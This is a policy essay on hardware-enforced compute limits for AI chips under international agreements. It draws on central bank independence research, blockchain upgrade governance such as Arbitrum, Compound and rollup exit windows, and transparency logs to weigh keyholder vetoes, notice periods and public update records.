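The most serious objection in the flexHEG proposal is that a state that has already escaped the rule could keep its rivals bound by it. Suppose a state secretly finds a flaw that frees a very large number of its own chips. Its rivals would want to lift their limits too, but they would need an update, which the cheating state could refuse to sign. It might even refuse to sign anything, so that its rivals' chips shut down when their current version expires.

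An extension signed by a smaller group would prevent the shutdown, but the chips would keep running under the old limit, so the cheating state would keep its advantage. According to the proposal, other states might respond with drastic, destabilizing action, and even the possibility could deter important states from joining.

The running example avoids this danger because B's own chips are not locked. Suppose instead that both sides lock their chips for twelve months and every update needs both signatures. The two-signature rule makes A's promise believable, but it also binds B after A cheats. If B discovers at the end of month five that A has found a way around its lock, B's chips stay locked for another seven months unless A agrees to release them.

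With three parties, lowering the threshold to two signatures would help, because the two honest states could then lift the limit on their own chips without the third. But any two states could also loosen the rule when nobody has cheated, so no state would have a veto. The device only counts signatures, so it cannot distinguish a justified release from collusion. With only two parties, the only options are to require both signatures or to let either side release itself.

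Shared consent therefore makes a mutual promise believable only if cheating is hard or the locks last a short time. B can accept A's veto more easily if the lock lasts three months than if it lasts three years.

### Veto players and central banks

No AI chip on the market has rules controlled by several keyholders, so the best evidence comes from governments. A law that makes a central bank independent is a promise about inflation, which the government can break by changing the law or pressuring the bank. Veto players, whose consent the government needs to change the law, are in much the same position as keyholders.

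Keefer and Stasavage (2002), in *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments*, argued that an independent central bank should reduce inflation only where there are several such veto players. They expected a fixed exchange rate to work equally well however many veto players there are, and to help most where the public cannot easily tell whether inflation comes from policy or from outside shocks. Their statistical tests, using new data on political institutions, strongly supported both predictions.

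This is the closest match to B's problem in the economic literature, because it concerns whether other people's consent makes a rule binding when the government could otherwise override it. It also suggests that keyholders would matter less for a promise that everyone can see being broken, such as a public exchange rate, than for a limit on A's training runs.

In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) start from the idea that bad policy flourishes when nothing constrains the people in power, citing North and Weingast (1989) among others. They used a standard index of constraints on the executive to compare how inflation changed after countries made their central banks more independent. Inflation fell in countries with intermediate constraints. The reforms had no effect in countries with the strongest constraints, and mostly none in those with the weakest.

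Zimbabwe is an example of a country with weak constraints on its government. A 1995 law gave its central bank a separate budget and made controlling inflation the only aim of monetary policy, but the law did little to restrain the government. In Britain, where constraints were strong, inflation was already low before the Bank of England became independent, so independence could do little to lower it further.

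B can likewise expect five signatures to add little if A's government can make all five keyholders sign, or if A was going to keep its promise anyway. The first case, where constraints on the government are weak, is less certain, because the data could not rule out that independence works as well under weak constraints as under intermediate ones.

The same paper describes a "seesaw effect". Where central bank reform reduced inflation, government spending tended to rise, apparently because politicians who could no longer please their supporters with loose monetary policy used the budget instead. This happened in Colombia and Argentina after the early 1990s. Similarly, if keyholders refuse to raise a developer's limit, the developer might rent unrestricted chips, since the keyholders can block an update but can't control what the developer does elsewhere.

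### How much the central bank evidence proves

All these results could have another explanation. A country that dislikes inflation may both protect its central bank and keep prices stable, so the protection itself may have had no effect. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that their findings are correlations, and that governments often free their central banks as part of a larger campaign against inflation. Argentina, for instance, set up a currency board shortly before making its central bank independent.

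*The limits of central bank independence for inflation performance* tried to isolate the effect of independence on inflation in up to 147 economies between 1970 and 2012. To remove the influence of inflation on independence, it used each country's degree of democracy to predict how independent its central bank would be, then compared inflation with the predicted independence. More independence went with higher inflation, the reverse of the usual result. Developing economies drove the reversal, which the paper attributes to poor transparency that lets central banks pursue aims other than stable prices.

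The method works only if democracy affects inflation solely through the central bank. The paper argues that it does, because even a government that wants to pay its debts by printing money needs a compliant central bank. The argument is reasonable, but the assumption is still strong because democracies differ from other states in so many ways. The paper also acknowledges that other studies of developing economies, some using similar methods, found that central bank independence does lower inflation.

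More recent work favours central bank independence. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that reforms that increased independence improved both discipline and credibility. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, found that independence affects inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. If keyholders' reputations build as slowly, B could rely on them less in the first year of an arrangement than in the tenth.

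On balance, the evidence supports Keefer and Stasavage's idea. But most of these studies measure whether independent banks lower inflation, not whether a veto player refuses when asked to approve breaking a promise, which is what B most wants to know.

### Replacing the people who hold the keys

A government that cannot change the rule may be able to change who applies it. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) covers 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. It classes a change as politically motivated if, for example, the government forced out a governor over policy or appointed an ally. When the procedure did not make the case clear, all three authors read the news coverage independently.

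After the announcement of a politically motivated change of governor, interest rates fell, and both inflation and expected inflation rose. The economy also grew faster for a time, which is the temptation that Barro and Gordon described. The estimates account for economic trends before each change, since a government may replace its governor because trouble is already coming. Deciding which changes were political still took judgment.

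Long-term inflation expectations responded more selectively, rising by about half a percentage point to a full point over two years when the new governor held unorthodox views, but not moving when a political appointee held orthodox ones. Long-term expected inflation was about 1 percentage point above target in countries where most changes of governor were political, and more than 2 points above where such changes were the norm. It had no such link with the central bank's legal independence.

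Hobbes's remark about controlling the controllers therefore applies to keyholders too. If A's government appoints three of five keyholders and three signatures are enough, it can obtain an update by replacing those three, without changing the list, the keys or the threshold. A new appointment can serve as an early warning because it may come months before anyone signs an update, so B would do well to ask what the new keyholder thinks of the limit.

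### High hurdles and large reversals

Latin American governments have used both methods. In *Central bank independence in Latin America*, Bodea and Garriga (2022) counted 13 legal reforms that reduced central bank independence between 1970 and 2019. In that period, governors left irregularly 234 times and on schedule 52 times. Many of the irregular departures date from before the 1990s, when central banks had little power that needed protecting, and they became rarer as the law gave governors more security.

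Most of the legal reversals were small. On an index of central bank independence from 0 to 1, reforms that increased independence raised a country's score by 0.23 on average, and reversals lowered it by about 0.1. Nine of the 13 reversals made it easier for the government to borrow from the central bank. In most of these countries a simple majority could change the law, so governments could take back the power they wanted without a long public fight. Venezuela did this in 2001 and 2009.

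Legal hurdles seem to delay governments. In 2010, Argentina's president tried to dismiss the central bank's governor, Martín Redrado, because he would not release reserves to pay foreign debt. Redrado argued that the law required Congress to take part in his dismissal. A judge reinstated him, but he resigned after three weeks of crisis.

Ecuador's central bank had much stronger protection because the constitution guaranteed its independence. President Rafael Correa's government campaigned openly against the bank, and in 2008 the bank's independence score fell from 0.83 to 0.46, by far the largest of the reversals. The score for its control over monetary policy fell from 1 to 0, while the score for the governor's job security, another part of the index, rose.

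Bodea and Garriga had expected this pattern. Governments make frequent small changes to a rule that is easy to change, and mostly leave it alone when it is hard to change. But a government determined to change a hard rule must mobilize so much support that it can then change a great deal. Ecuador is a single case, so it can only illustrate the idea, but it suggests that B should not treat a high threshold as protection against a large and determined coalition. The rise in job security is also a warning, because keyholders can stay in office with every formal protection while someone changes what their keys control.

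### When keyholders agree

Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain, is a recent example. It uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets on a blockchain and move them only under set rules. Owners of its token, ARB, vote on changes to these contracts, but a Security Council can also upgrade them in an emergency.

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole funds from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Security Council acted within about a day. *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, reports that the council temporarily upgraded a contract, moved about 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB out of addresses linked to the hack, and then restored the old code. Other users' funds were not affected. Binance later said it had won a worldwide freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing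 order for stolen crypto*.

Normally, only someone with the key to an address can move what it holds. Arbitrum's council moved funds from an address without having the key or asking whoever did. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) puts the value at $30 million and notes that the move raised new questions about who controls the network's upgrades.

The case is no evidence that keyholders approve bad updates, since few people will sympathize with the hackers. But it fits the condition for a blocking group, because the only party that lost from the upgrade had no say in it and the council had strong reasons to agree. A rule under several keyholders lasts only until enough of them want the same exception, so B would have to hope that they never see A's request as justified.

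Returning the assets requires a vote of token holders. On 5 November, Binance proposed the return and estimated that the process would take about 49 days, including roughly 18 for a waiting period and the final steps. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by early December the vote had passed its quorum of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour.

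Binance's proposal also shows how outsiders can change a keyholder's incentives. Three Binance companies promised unlimited cover against legal claims to the council's members, the foundation and the company behind Arbitrum. Such promises are a normal precaution when people act on someone else's behalf, but A could make the same offer to the keyholders of its chips, and it would remove one of their reasons to refuse a bad update. Binance also said it would pause the transfer if a court forbade it, so a judge could still stop what the token holders had approved.

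On Arbitrum, the emergency route took about a day and the ordinary one takes about seven weeks. If A's chips had both routes, A would naturally try to describe its need for a higher limit as an emergency. B would then depend on the keyholders who can act fastest, no matter how many others can vote on ordinary updates.

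## Whether advance notice of a change protects those who relied on the rule

A waiting period can help B even if every keyholder agrees to a bad update. With a delayed update, the keyholders sign and announce a new limit, but A's chips keep enforcing the old one for a fixed period. The wait may make A less willing to raise the limit. Even if it doesn't, it may give B time to prepare.

### How a chip can enforce a wait

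The chip has to count the days itself, because the holder could backdate a date written in the update file. It should start its own clock when it receives the signed update and keep the old rule until, say, 90 days have passed. Its attestation also has to list any pending update. Otherwise A could load the file in April without B learning of the change until it took effect in July.

The wait must apply to changes in the wait itself. If an immediate update can cut the 90-day wait to zero, A will install that update first and raise its limit the same afternoon.

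A waiting period makes a twelve-month promise more credible, even if the holder is just as likely to give way, because updates signed near the end of the year take effect only after the promise has expired. In the earlier example, the holder had a 3 percent chance of giving way each month, and the limit had a 69 percent chance of lasting the year. With a three-month wait, only updates signed in the first nine months can take effect in time, so the limit's chance of lasting rises to 0.97^9, or about 76 percent. That is just above the 75 percent that B needed before slowing down.

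B's threshold falls too if notice makes a broken promise less harmful. The threshold was 75 percent because B would lose three times as much from a broken promise as it would gain from a kept one. If notice halves that loss, the threshold falls to 60 percent.

### Delay as a cure for impatience

David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) shows how a delay can restrain someone who remains free to act. In the paper's model, a saver holds two assets. She can spend one immediately and sell the other whenever she likes, but the money from the sale arrives one period later.

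The delay works because of how she discounts the future. She gives a benefit today a weight of 1 and benefits in later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where δ is the ordinary discount factor and β, a number below 1, is an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. If β is 0.6 and δ is close to 1, a dollar next month is worth about 60 cents to her today, but she hardly cares whether a dollar comes in one month or two. All the consequences of selling the slow asset are in the future, so β applies to them equally and doesn't affect her choice.

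A's managers might be impatient in the same way. Suppose an oversized run would gain them 100 in the month it takes place and lose them 130 in trust a month later. If an update allowing the run takes effect at once, they value the run at 100 − 0.6 × 130 = 22 and sign the update. If the update takes effect after a month, they value the run at 0.6 × (100 − 130) = −18 and don't sign.

If the run is worth 200, the managers value an immediate update at 122 and a delayed one at 0.6 × (200 − 130) = 42, so they sign in both cases. The wait removes only the extra appeal of an immediate gain. A's new design in month seven will probably still be worth training in month ten, and if A's engineers foresee the need, they can request the update three months early. Kydland and Prescott's planner was tempted without being impatient, so a wait would not restrain such a planner.

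Laibson also explains that credit can remove the restraint by letting people spend today against assets they cannot sell until tomorrow. The share of American families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16 percent in 1970 to 54 percent in 1989, and Laibson suggests that easier credit may help explain why Americans saved less in the 1980s. An emergency procedure that lets A raise its limit immediately would similarly undo a waiting period.

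### How long B needs

If A's motive is lasting, the notice period has to be at least as long as B's response time. If B needs 90 days to get back to full speed and the notice period is 30 days, A can train above the old limit for 60 days while B is still getting ready. B's 90 days must include the time it takes to notice the announcement and decide what to do.

Sufficient notice can also remove A's reason for amending the rule, if A gains only by catching B unprepared. In the inflation model, surprise has no benefit once B can adjust fully in time. But A may want a larger AI model for other reasons, such as selling access to it. A will then announce the change and go ahead, and B will be prepared for a race it had hoped to avoid.

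A can use the notice period too. It cannot start the oversized run, but it can prepare the data, test the design at small scale and arrange the electricity, so that training begins on the first permitted day.

Long enough notice stops B's losses from growing, but it doesn't return what B has already given up. If B has worked at half speed for six months, it is three months behind where it would have been. B would therefore be wise to make only sacrifices it can reverse within the notice period.

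Arms treaties also use notice periods to give other governments time to negotiate or prepare. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, lets a member withdraw after three months' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required six months. A state willing to break a treaty can ignore its notice period, but a chip that enforced the period could make this much harder.

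### How large a head start matters

B may be reasonably safe even if the notice period is somewhat shorter than the time B needs to respond, because a small head start may not be worth the risk for A. The stability model described earlier, from Aarne and Petrie's *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025), helps show how small the head start must be. In that model, an agreement is stable while U × (1 − d) × w stays below 1, where U is the value of winning a race, d is the chance of catastrophe, and w is the first defector's chance of winning.

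The model has only two sides, and each either cooperates or defects. Once one side is caught defecting, the other abandons the agreement too. Losing the race is valued at zero, the same as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie base their figure for d partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They argue that the risk would be higher without international coordination, so they set d at 10 percent.

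The model does not include notice periods, but they are easy to add. Suppose w is one half when neither side has a head start and rises by 10 percentage points for every 30 days of head start. If B needs 90 days to respond, A must give at least the notice in the last column.

| Value of winning, U | Chance of catastrophe, d | Highest stable w | Longest safe head start | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
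| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 | 72 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 | 60 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | 16 days | 74 days |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 | 73 days | 17 days |

The link between days and w is invented, but the table shows how much the answer depends on the value A places on victory. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, thirty days' notice is enough when A values victory at 1.5 but far too little when A values it at 2. B cannot observe that value, so it has good reason to insist on notice that covers its whole response time.

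If d is above 1 − 1/U, neither side gains by defecting, however large its head start. With U at 1.5, that means a chance of catastrophe above one third. (Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U, which is correct only when U is 2.)

The paper acknowledges that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes defection more tempting than the model implies. If losing is worth 0.2 instead of zero, the highest stable w in the first row falls from 0.74 to 0.70. The model also assumes that the sides start level. At the values in the first row, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would do better to stay out of the agreement unless the other side offered concessions.

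Aarne and Petrie lean towards verification because a side whose chips are not locked can respond to a breach immediately. A waiting period strengthens their case when both sides have locks. If B's chips also take 90 days to accept a looser limit, B stays bound for 90 days after discovering that A has cheated. The problem does not arise in the running example, where only A has a lock.

Verification has weaknesses too. When an agreement collapses, everyone has unrestricted chips ready, so the race that follows could be very fast. And if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, even a prompt response would come too late, though Aarne and Petrie don't think so quick an advantage is currently plausible.

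### Exit windows on blockchain networks

Some blockchain networks have made advance notice a technical requirement. A rollup processes transactions outside Ethereum and records the results there. Its users' money sits in smart contracts on Ethereum that the rollup's operators can often upgrade, so a malicious upgrade could steal it. Notice takes the form of an exit window, which is the time users have to withdraw before an upgrade takes effect.

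L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a widely used system for rating rollups, requires a Stage 1 rollup to give users at least 7 days to leave before an upgrade, unless its Security Council makes the change. Stage 2 requires 30 days, even for upgrades that token holders have voted for. At that stage, the council may act immediately only on bugs that the blockchain itself can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other.

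Users have less time to decide than the full notice period if withdrawing also takes time. IPTF, which publishes design guidance on Ethereum's website, notes that the requirement counts the upgrade delay minus any withdrawal delay. If an upgrade takes 30 days and a withdrawal takes 7, users have 23 days to decide. Similarly, if A gives 100 days' notice and B needs 90 to return to its former pace, B has only 10 days to decide whether A is serious.

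A fixed waiting period before an upgrade can fail to protect users even if it looks long enough. In *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain ZK Rollups*, Chaliasos, Firsov and Livshits (2024) used a program to search for sequences of events that break a design. They warn that an attacker could fill the withdrawal queue so that honest users are still waiting when the upgrade takes effect, and they propose a four-step remedy.

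1. The operator announces the upgrade publicly.
2. Users submit their withdrawals during a fixed period.
3. The system stops accepting new requests and processes every one in the queue.
4. Only then does the upgrade take effect.

The final step can happen only once the date has passed and users have got out. B faces a similar risk if A can obstruct its response, for example by renting all the spare computing capacity that B would need to catch up. But while a chip can check whether a queue is empty, it can't easily check whether B is ready. If the update waited for B to confirm that it was ready, B would have a veto. The practical alternative is to base the notice period on how long B would need if A were trying to slow it down.

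Most rollups can be upgraded without giving users time to withdraw first. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) examined L2BEAT's data on 129 projects in July 2025 and found that 111 (86 percent) allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. It recommends an exit window of at least 30 days for non-emergency changes that affect users' ability to withdraw.

Ishmaev and colleagues also collected 32 public incidents from 2022 to 2025. Most were service interruptions, and few seem to have come from the lack of an exit window. Operators may rarely abuse instant upgrades, perhaps because they want to keep their customers. But this record is weak evidence about A, which might need to abuse its power only once. Ishmaev and colleagues caution that the absence of incidents does not make the danger less serious, because users could lose everything in a single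 bad upgrade.

Rollup users are also better placed than B because those who withdraw in time get all their money back, whereas B cannot recover the months in which it worked more slowly.

### A repair that had to wait

Delays hold up good updates as well as bad ones. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, had this problem in 2021. It rewarded users with a token called COMP, whose holders voted on changes to the code. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that a mandatory wait was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code.

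On 29 September 2021, a Compound update called Proposal 62 took effect with a bug that let some users claim far too many tokens. It had passed with 729,781 votes in favour and none against, according to Compound's newsletter. Robert Leshner, the founder of the company behind Compound, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change would take seven days, The Block reported in *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. He put the greatest possible loss at 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million.

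That estimate held only until the weekend. Most of the tokens were in a separate reserve, which released them whenever anyone called a particular function. Nobody had called it for weeks, and developers hoped that a fix would arrive before anyone did. On Sunday somebody called it, moving another 202,472 COMP, worth about $68 million, into the faulty contract. Four users soon took $21.5 million of it, according to Forkast's *Bug bites DeFi protocol Compound again*.

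The repair took effect more than a week after the bug did. Cryptonewz's *Compound Contract Bug Keeps Infesting Before Fix Can be Implemented* reports Leshner's total of about 490,000 COMP, of which users had returned about 117,000 by then. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* valued the loss at about $162 million. About two fifths of the tokens became available to claim while the repair was waiting to take effect.

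Proposal 62 had gone through the same process, and nobody stopped it even though its code was public for about eight days before it took effect. Notice gives people a chance to object only if someone reads the new code carefully enough to see what is wrong.

A 90-day wait before updating A's chips could do much more harm. If engineers find a flaw that lets A evade its limit, A would learn where the flaw is from the announced patch and then have three months to exploit it. Slow patches would therefore remove part of the advantage an updatable chip can have over a frozen one.

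### Emergency updates that can only tighten

In *flexHEG*, a talk on his own design, Dalrymple (2025) asks for rules that authorities can update about every ten minutes, so that they can respond to an AI catastrophe. If authorities could also use the same procedure to loosen a rule, B would have ten minutes' notice instead of 90 days.

A possible solution is to let updates that lower A's limit take effect at once and make updates that raise it wait. This would preserve A's promise to B, since no emergency update could let A train more than it had agreed to. It would also let engineers block a newly discovered loophole immediately, which Compound had no way to do, while a permanent repair went through the normal wait.

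The chip must be able to identify which updates are stricter. This is simple if an update only lowers the limit from 10^26 operations, but much harder if it replaces the code that counts operations. A chip could accept the first kind of update immediately and delay the second.

An emergency limit also needs an end date. If A's limit falls to 10^25 during a crisis, it should return automatically to 10^26 when the crisis is over. Otherwise A would have to wait 90 days to return to a limit B had already agreed to. The automatic increase must stop at 10^26, or a short restriction could be used to raise the limit without notice.

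Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, proposes a similar arrangement for rollups in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025). Some people worry that six of a council's eight members could not sign a repair quickly enough. Buterin would let any single member delay withdrawals for one or two weeks to give the others time to act, but that member could not permanently change the rule alone.

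However, this procedure removes most of the protection that a waiting period would give A. If every update took 90 days, A could negotiate or go to court before a stricter rule took effect. With a fast procedure, whoever holds the key could stop A's training run partway through and demand something in return for restarting it.

A rule that must take effect in ten minutes also requires constant contact. The chips would have to stop whenever a fresh message failed to arrive, because otherwise A could avoid a stricter limit by disconnecting them. A broken antenna could therefore shut down A's data centre within ten minutes. Dalrymple wants owners to be able to trust that only openly disclosed policies can restrict their chips. A would then know why its chips had stopped, but it would still have had no time to prepare.

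Limits on the emergency power would reduce A's risk. L2BEAT's *Stages update* allows a group outside the Security Council to pause a rollup only if the pause expires and the group must then wait before pausing again. If a pause on A's chips could last 14 days and the next could not start for another 90, A would lose at most about 13 percent of its computing time over the long run. The 90-day wait would have to apply to the keyholders as a group, because eight keyholders who each had a separate right to a 14-day pause could take turns and stop A's chips for 112 days.

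Even a pause can harm people who did nothing wrong. Within hours, Compound's developers drafted a proposal to suspend the token rewards, but its author withdrew it after the vote because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming those rewards. A sudden stop on A's chips could also cut off customers whose work has nothing to do with the oversized run.

Some emergencies call for a higher limit, for instance if A needs a stronger model to defend computer networks. A procedure that can only tighten the rule would not help, and A would have to wait the full 90 days. The wait exists to protect B, so the chips could accept a higher limit immediately if B also signed the update.

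## Whether a public record of updates deters abuse

B can use a notice period only if it learns that the holder has signed an update. Attestation shows B which rule a chip is running, but only for chips B can query, and A might keep a few thousand out of reach. A public update log solves this problem if every chip rejects updates that aren't in the log. The holder can still loosen A's limit, but B will be able to find the update in the log.

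### How an update gets into the log

The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, which condenses a list of any length into a single hash. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. Changing an old entry would change the root. An update for A's chips would go through four steps.

1. The holder signs the update and sends its hash to the log's operator, who adds it to the end of the list and publishes the new root.
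2. Independent servers called witnesses check the new root against the last one they signed. The operator supplies a consistency proof, a short set of hashes showing that the old list is the beginning of the new one. In the procedure in *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026), a witness signs only if this proof is valid and the list has grown.
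3. The chip receives the update, the witnesses' signatures and an inclusion proof, which contains the hashes needed to get from the update's own hash up to the root. For a log with a million entries, that is about 20 hashes.
4. The chip recomputes the root and counts the witnesses' signatures. If the root doesn't match or there are too few signatures, it rejects the update, even if every keyholder has signed it.

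The chip can do all of this without an internet connection.

In a split-view attack, the log's operator shows A's chips a version of the log that contains the update and shows B a version that doesn't. Witnesses guard against this because an honest witness will not sign the roots of two conflicting versions. Suppose there are 15 witnesses, and both B and the chips require ten signatures on a root. Two conflicting roots would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. The operator could still keep showing B last week's genuine version, so B should treat the absence of newly signed roots as a warning.

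In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) present CoSi, a system that combines many witnesses' signatures into one of about 100 bytes. In their tests, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds, whereas collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. They suggest software updates as one use, with witnesses checking that only one file exists for each version number.

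Syta and colleagues argue that witnesses deter abuse even if they check very little, because a stolen or coerced key loses much of its value when nobody can use it secretly. This helps when a government orders the keyholders to sign an update and keep quiet about it, a case that k-of-n approval handles badly. The government could still get the update signed, but it would appear in the log.

### Logs that devices check and logs that people check

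A log is much weaker if devices don't check it. Google has published a log of Pixel system software since the Pixel 6. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, an owner checks a phone by connecting it to a computer and running a program that prints "OK" or "FAILURE". An owner who never does this gets no warning from the log. If A's chips worked this way, A would be the owner and would have no reason to run the program.

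An iPhone automatically checks the servers of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the phone, before sending them user data. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server attests to the software it is running, and the phone encrypts a request only for servers whose software appears in a public log. A server running an unlogged version would therefore receive no user data.

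In Apple's system, the party that needs protection owns the device that does the checking, and it can withhold something the server needs. B has nothing comparable to withhold from A's chips, so the chips themselves must reject unlogged updates. The check would belong in the guarantee processor, inside the same enclosure as the limit.

In June 2026, Apple began running some requests on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only record listing all the Google hardware in the system, and says the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. Google also extended its Android log that year to cover its own apps and some parts of the operating system released after 1 May 2026. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* says that if a Google-signed app released after that date is missing from the log, Google did not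 intend to release it.

Independent witnessing is less developed than the logs. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency*, the technical page for one of the new logs, says only that Google plans to connect that log to a public network of witnesses, although davek, one of the people behind Google's announcement, calls the Android log "independently witnessed" in the post *Binaries Under Doormats*. Google's own witnesses are for testing and staging, and the production version is still in preparation, according to transparency.dev, a site about such logs. Another network has 15 purpose-built devices with custodians around the world, but transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* acknowledges that a single Google team is behind all of them, so B could not count them as 15 independent witnesses.

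### What the log leaves out

A log prevents secret changes but not open ones. If the holder signs a limit of 10^27 and publishes it, A's chips will find a valid log entry and accept the new limit. Apple likewise keeps complete control over the software in Private Cloud Compute, and the log only stops Apple from using that control in secret.

A log of hashes doesn't show what the code does. As transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." For example, a patch that stops counting certain kinds of arithmetic would appear as another hash, and the witnesses would sign the new root because they don't examine the contents.

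B therefore also needs the source code, and proof that the published source produced the file on the chip. A reproducible build provides this proof. The developer sets up the build so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. B can then compile the source and compare the resulting file's hash with the one in the log. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes a log for software packages, with monitors that rebuild each package to detect whether a distributor has altered the finished program without altering its source.

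Apple publishes less than this. It promises to release the compiled software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it, but it releases source code only for some security-critical parts. Jeff Johnson, a critic quoted by mjtsai (2024), called Apple's transparency "a bad joke" because researchers would have to work out most of the code's behaviour from the compiled program. A 90-day delay would be particularly bad for B because it could use up an entire 90-day notice period.

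The designers of A's chips might also want to keep part of the rule secret. Dalrymple says flexHEG policies should be public "to a certain extent" but may include confidential data for safety tests. If a rule lets A exceed 10^26 for a model that passes a secret test, B could see from the log that the test had changed but not whether it had become easier. The numerical limit and the code that counts operations don't need to be secret, so A could publish both in full.

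### What publicity costs A

A log deters A only if A loses something when B sees a looser limit. Barro and Gordon, whose paper supplied the inflation model, also ask whether fear of losing trust can replace a binding rule. In their model, the public punishes a broken promise by expecting high inflation for a while.

In the earlier example, suppose A promises an overshoot of no more than m, and B believes it. If A keeps the promise, its loss is m²/2. If A breaks it, its best overshoot is 4, which reduces its loss for that period by (4 − m)²/2. B then distrusts A for one period and expects an overshoot of 4, so A's loss in that period is 8 instead of m²/2. After that, B trusts A again.

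Let δ be the weight A gives to the next period, so that at δ = 0.9 a loss next period counts for 90 percent of the same loss today. A keeps its promise if

(4 − m)²/2 ≤ δ × (8 − m²/2).

Dividing both sides by (4 − m)/2 gives 4 − m ≤ δ × (4 + m). The lowest overshoot A can believably promise is therefore

m = 4(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9 this is 0.21, close to the ideal of zero, and at δ = 0.5 it is 1.33. Patience makes A more believable. Rogoff reports a matching result from Barro and Gordon in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, and for this reason he suggests giving central bankers long terms in office.

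B can punish only the breaches it notices. If it notices half of them, A expects half the punishment, so a δ of 0.9 deters A about as much as a δ of 0.45 would if B noticed every breach.

| Weight on the next period, δ | B always notices | B notices half the time | B notices a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.40 | 3.11 |

A log that the chips check could move B from the middle column to the first. This would also benefit A, whose loss per period at δ = 0.9 would fall from about 1.15 to 0.02.

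Longer punishments can make up for poor detection. At δ = 0.9, sustaining an overshoot of zero takes two periods of distrust if B notices every breach and three if it notices only half. But B also has to race during each period of distrust, so it may not want to carry out a long punishment.

The model also does not establish whether B would respond as A fears. Rogoff warns that reputation is fragile because the same model has many possible outcomes, including one in which trust never develops. He argues that a government should say what will happen if it cheats, and that a rule must be simple enough for the public to know when punishment should begin. For example, A and B could agree in January that any logged increase above 10^26 without B's signature ends B's slowdown that day.

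A log covers only updates. Like a keyholder's refusal, it may push A towards other ways round the limit, such as renting unrestricted chips.

### A last month, or a very large prize

Reputation restrains A only if A expects to need B's trust later. Suppose both know that December is the last month in which that trust is worth anything. A then has nothing to lose by raising its limit in December, and B expects it to do so. Since B will distrust A in December whatever happens in November, A has nothing to lose in November either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so B has no reason to believe the promise even in January.

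A twelve-month promise can avoid this if A and B expect to make another one afterwards, or don't know when their dealings will end. If each period has a 20 percent chance of being the last, a δ of 0.9 has the same effect as a δ of 0.72, and the lowest overshoot A can promise rises from 0.21 to 0.65. But AI developers may expect the race to end at a definite point, and the closer they think it is, the less a reputation is worth.

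A single large gain from breaking a promise can also outweigh the losses from all later distrust. In the inflation model, A gains b²/2 by surprising B, where b is the value of surprise. At the usual value of b = 4, the gain is 8. If B never trusted A again, A would lose 8 in every later period, which is worth 72 today at δ = 0.9. A would therefore break its promise in any period when b exceeded 12, three times its usual value. In the emergency considered earlier, b was 20, well above that threshold.

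A could lose less than 72. If the oversized run gives A a permanent lead, A may no longer care whether B slows down. In that case, B would still get a warning from the log, but the log would not deter A. How much the warning helped would depend on how quickly B could respond.

Rogoff suggests that a government could make breaking a promise more harmful to itself by tying several promises together, so that breaking one damages its reputation for keeping them all. If A's customers and its government also relied on logged rules, A would have more to lose than just B's cooperation.

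### Whether anyone reads the log

The table shows how much depends on B noticing a breach, and a log entry doesn't help B notice one if nobody reads it. Certificate Transparency has the longest track record. Websites prove their identity with certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. A false certificate could help an attacker impersonate a bank, so the authorities publish the certificates they issue in public logs. Devices check these logs, in that Chrome and Safari don't trust certificates that are missing from them. Google says on its Pixel page that the system has greatly reduced the number of wrongly issued certificates, although it gives no figures.

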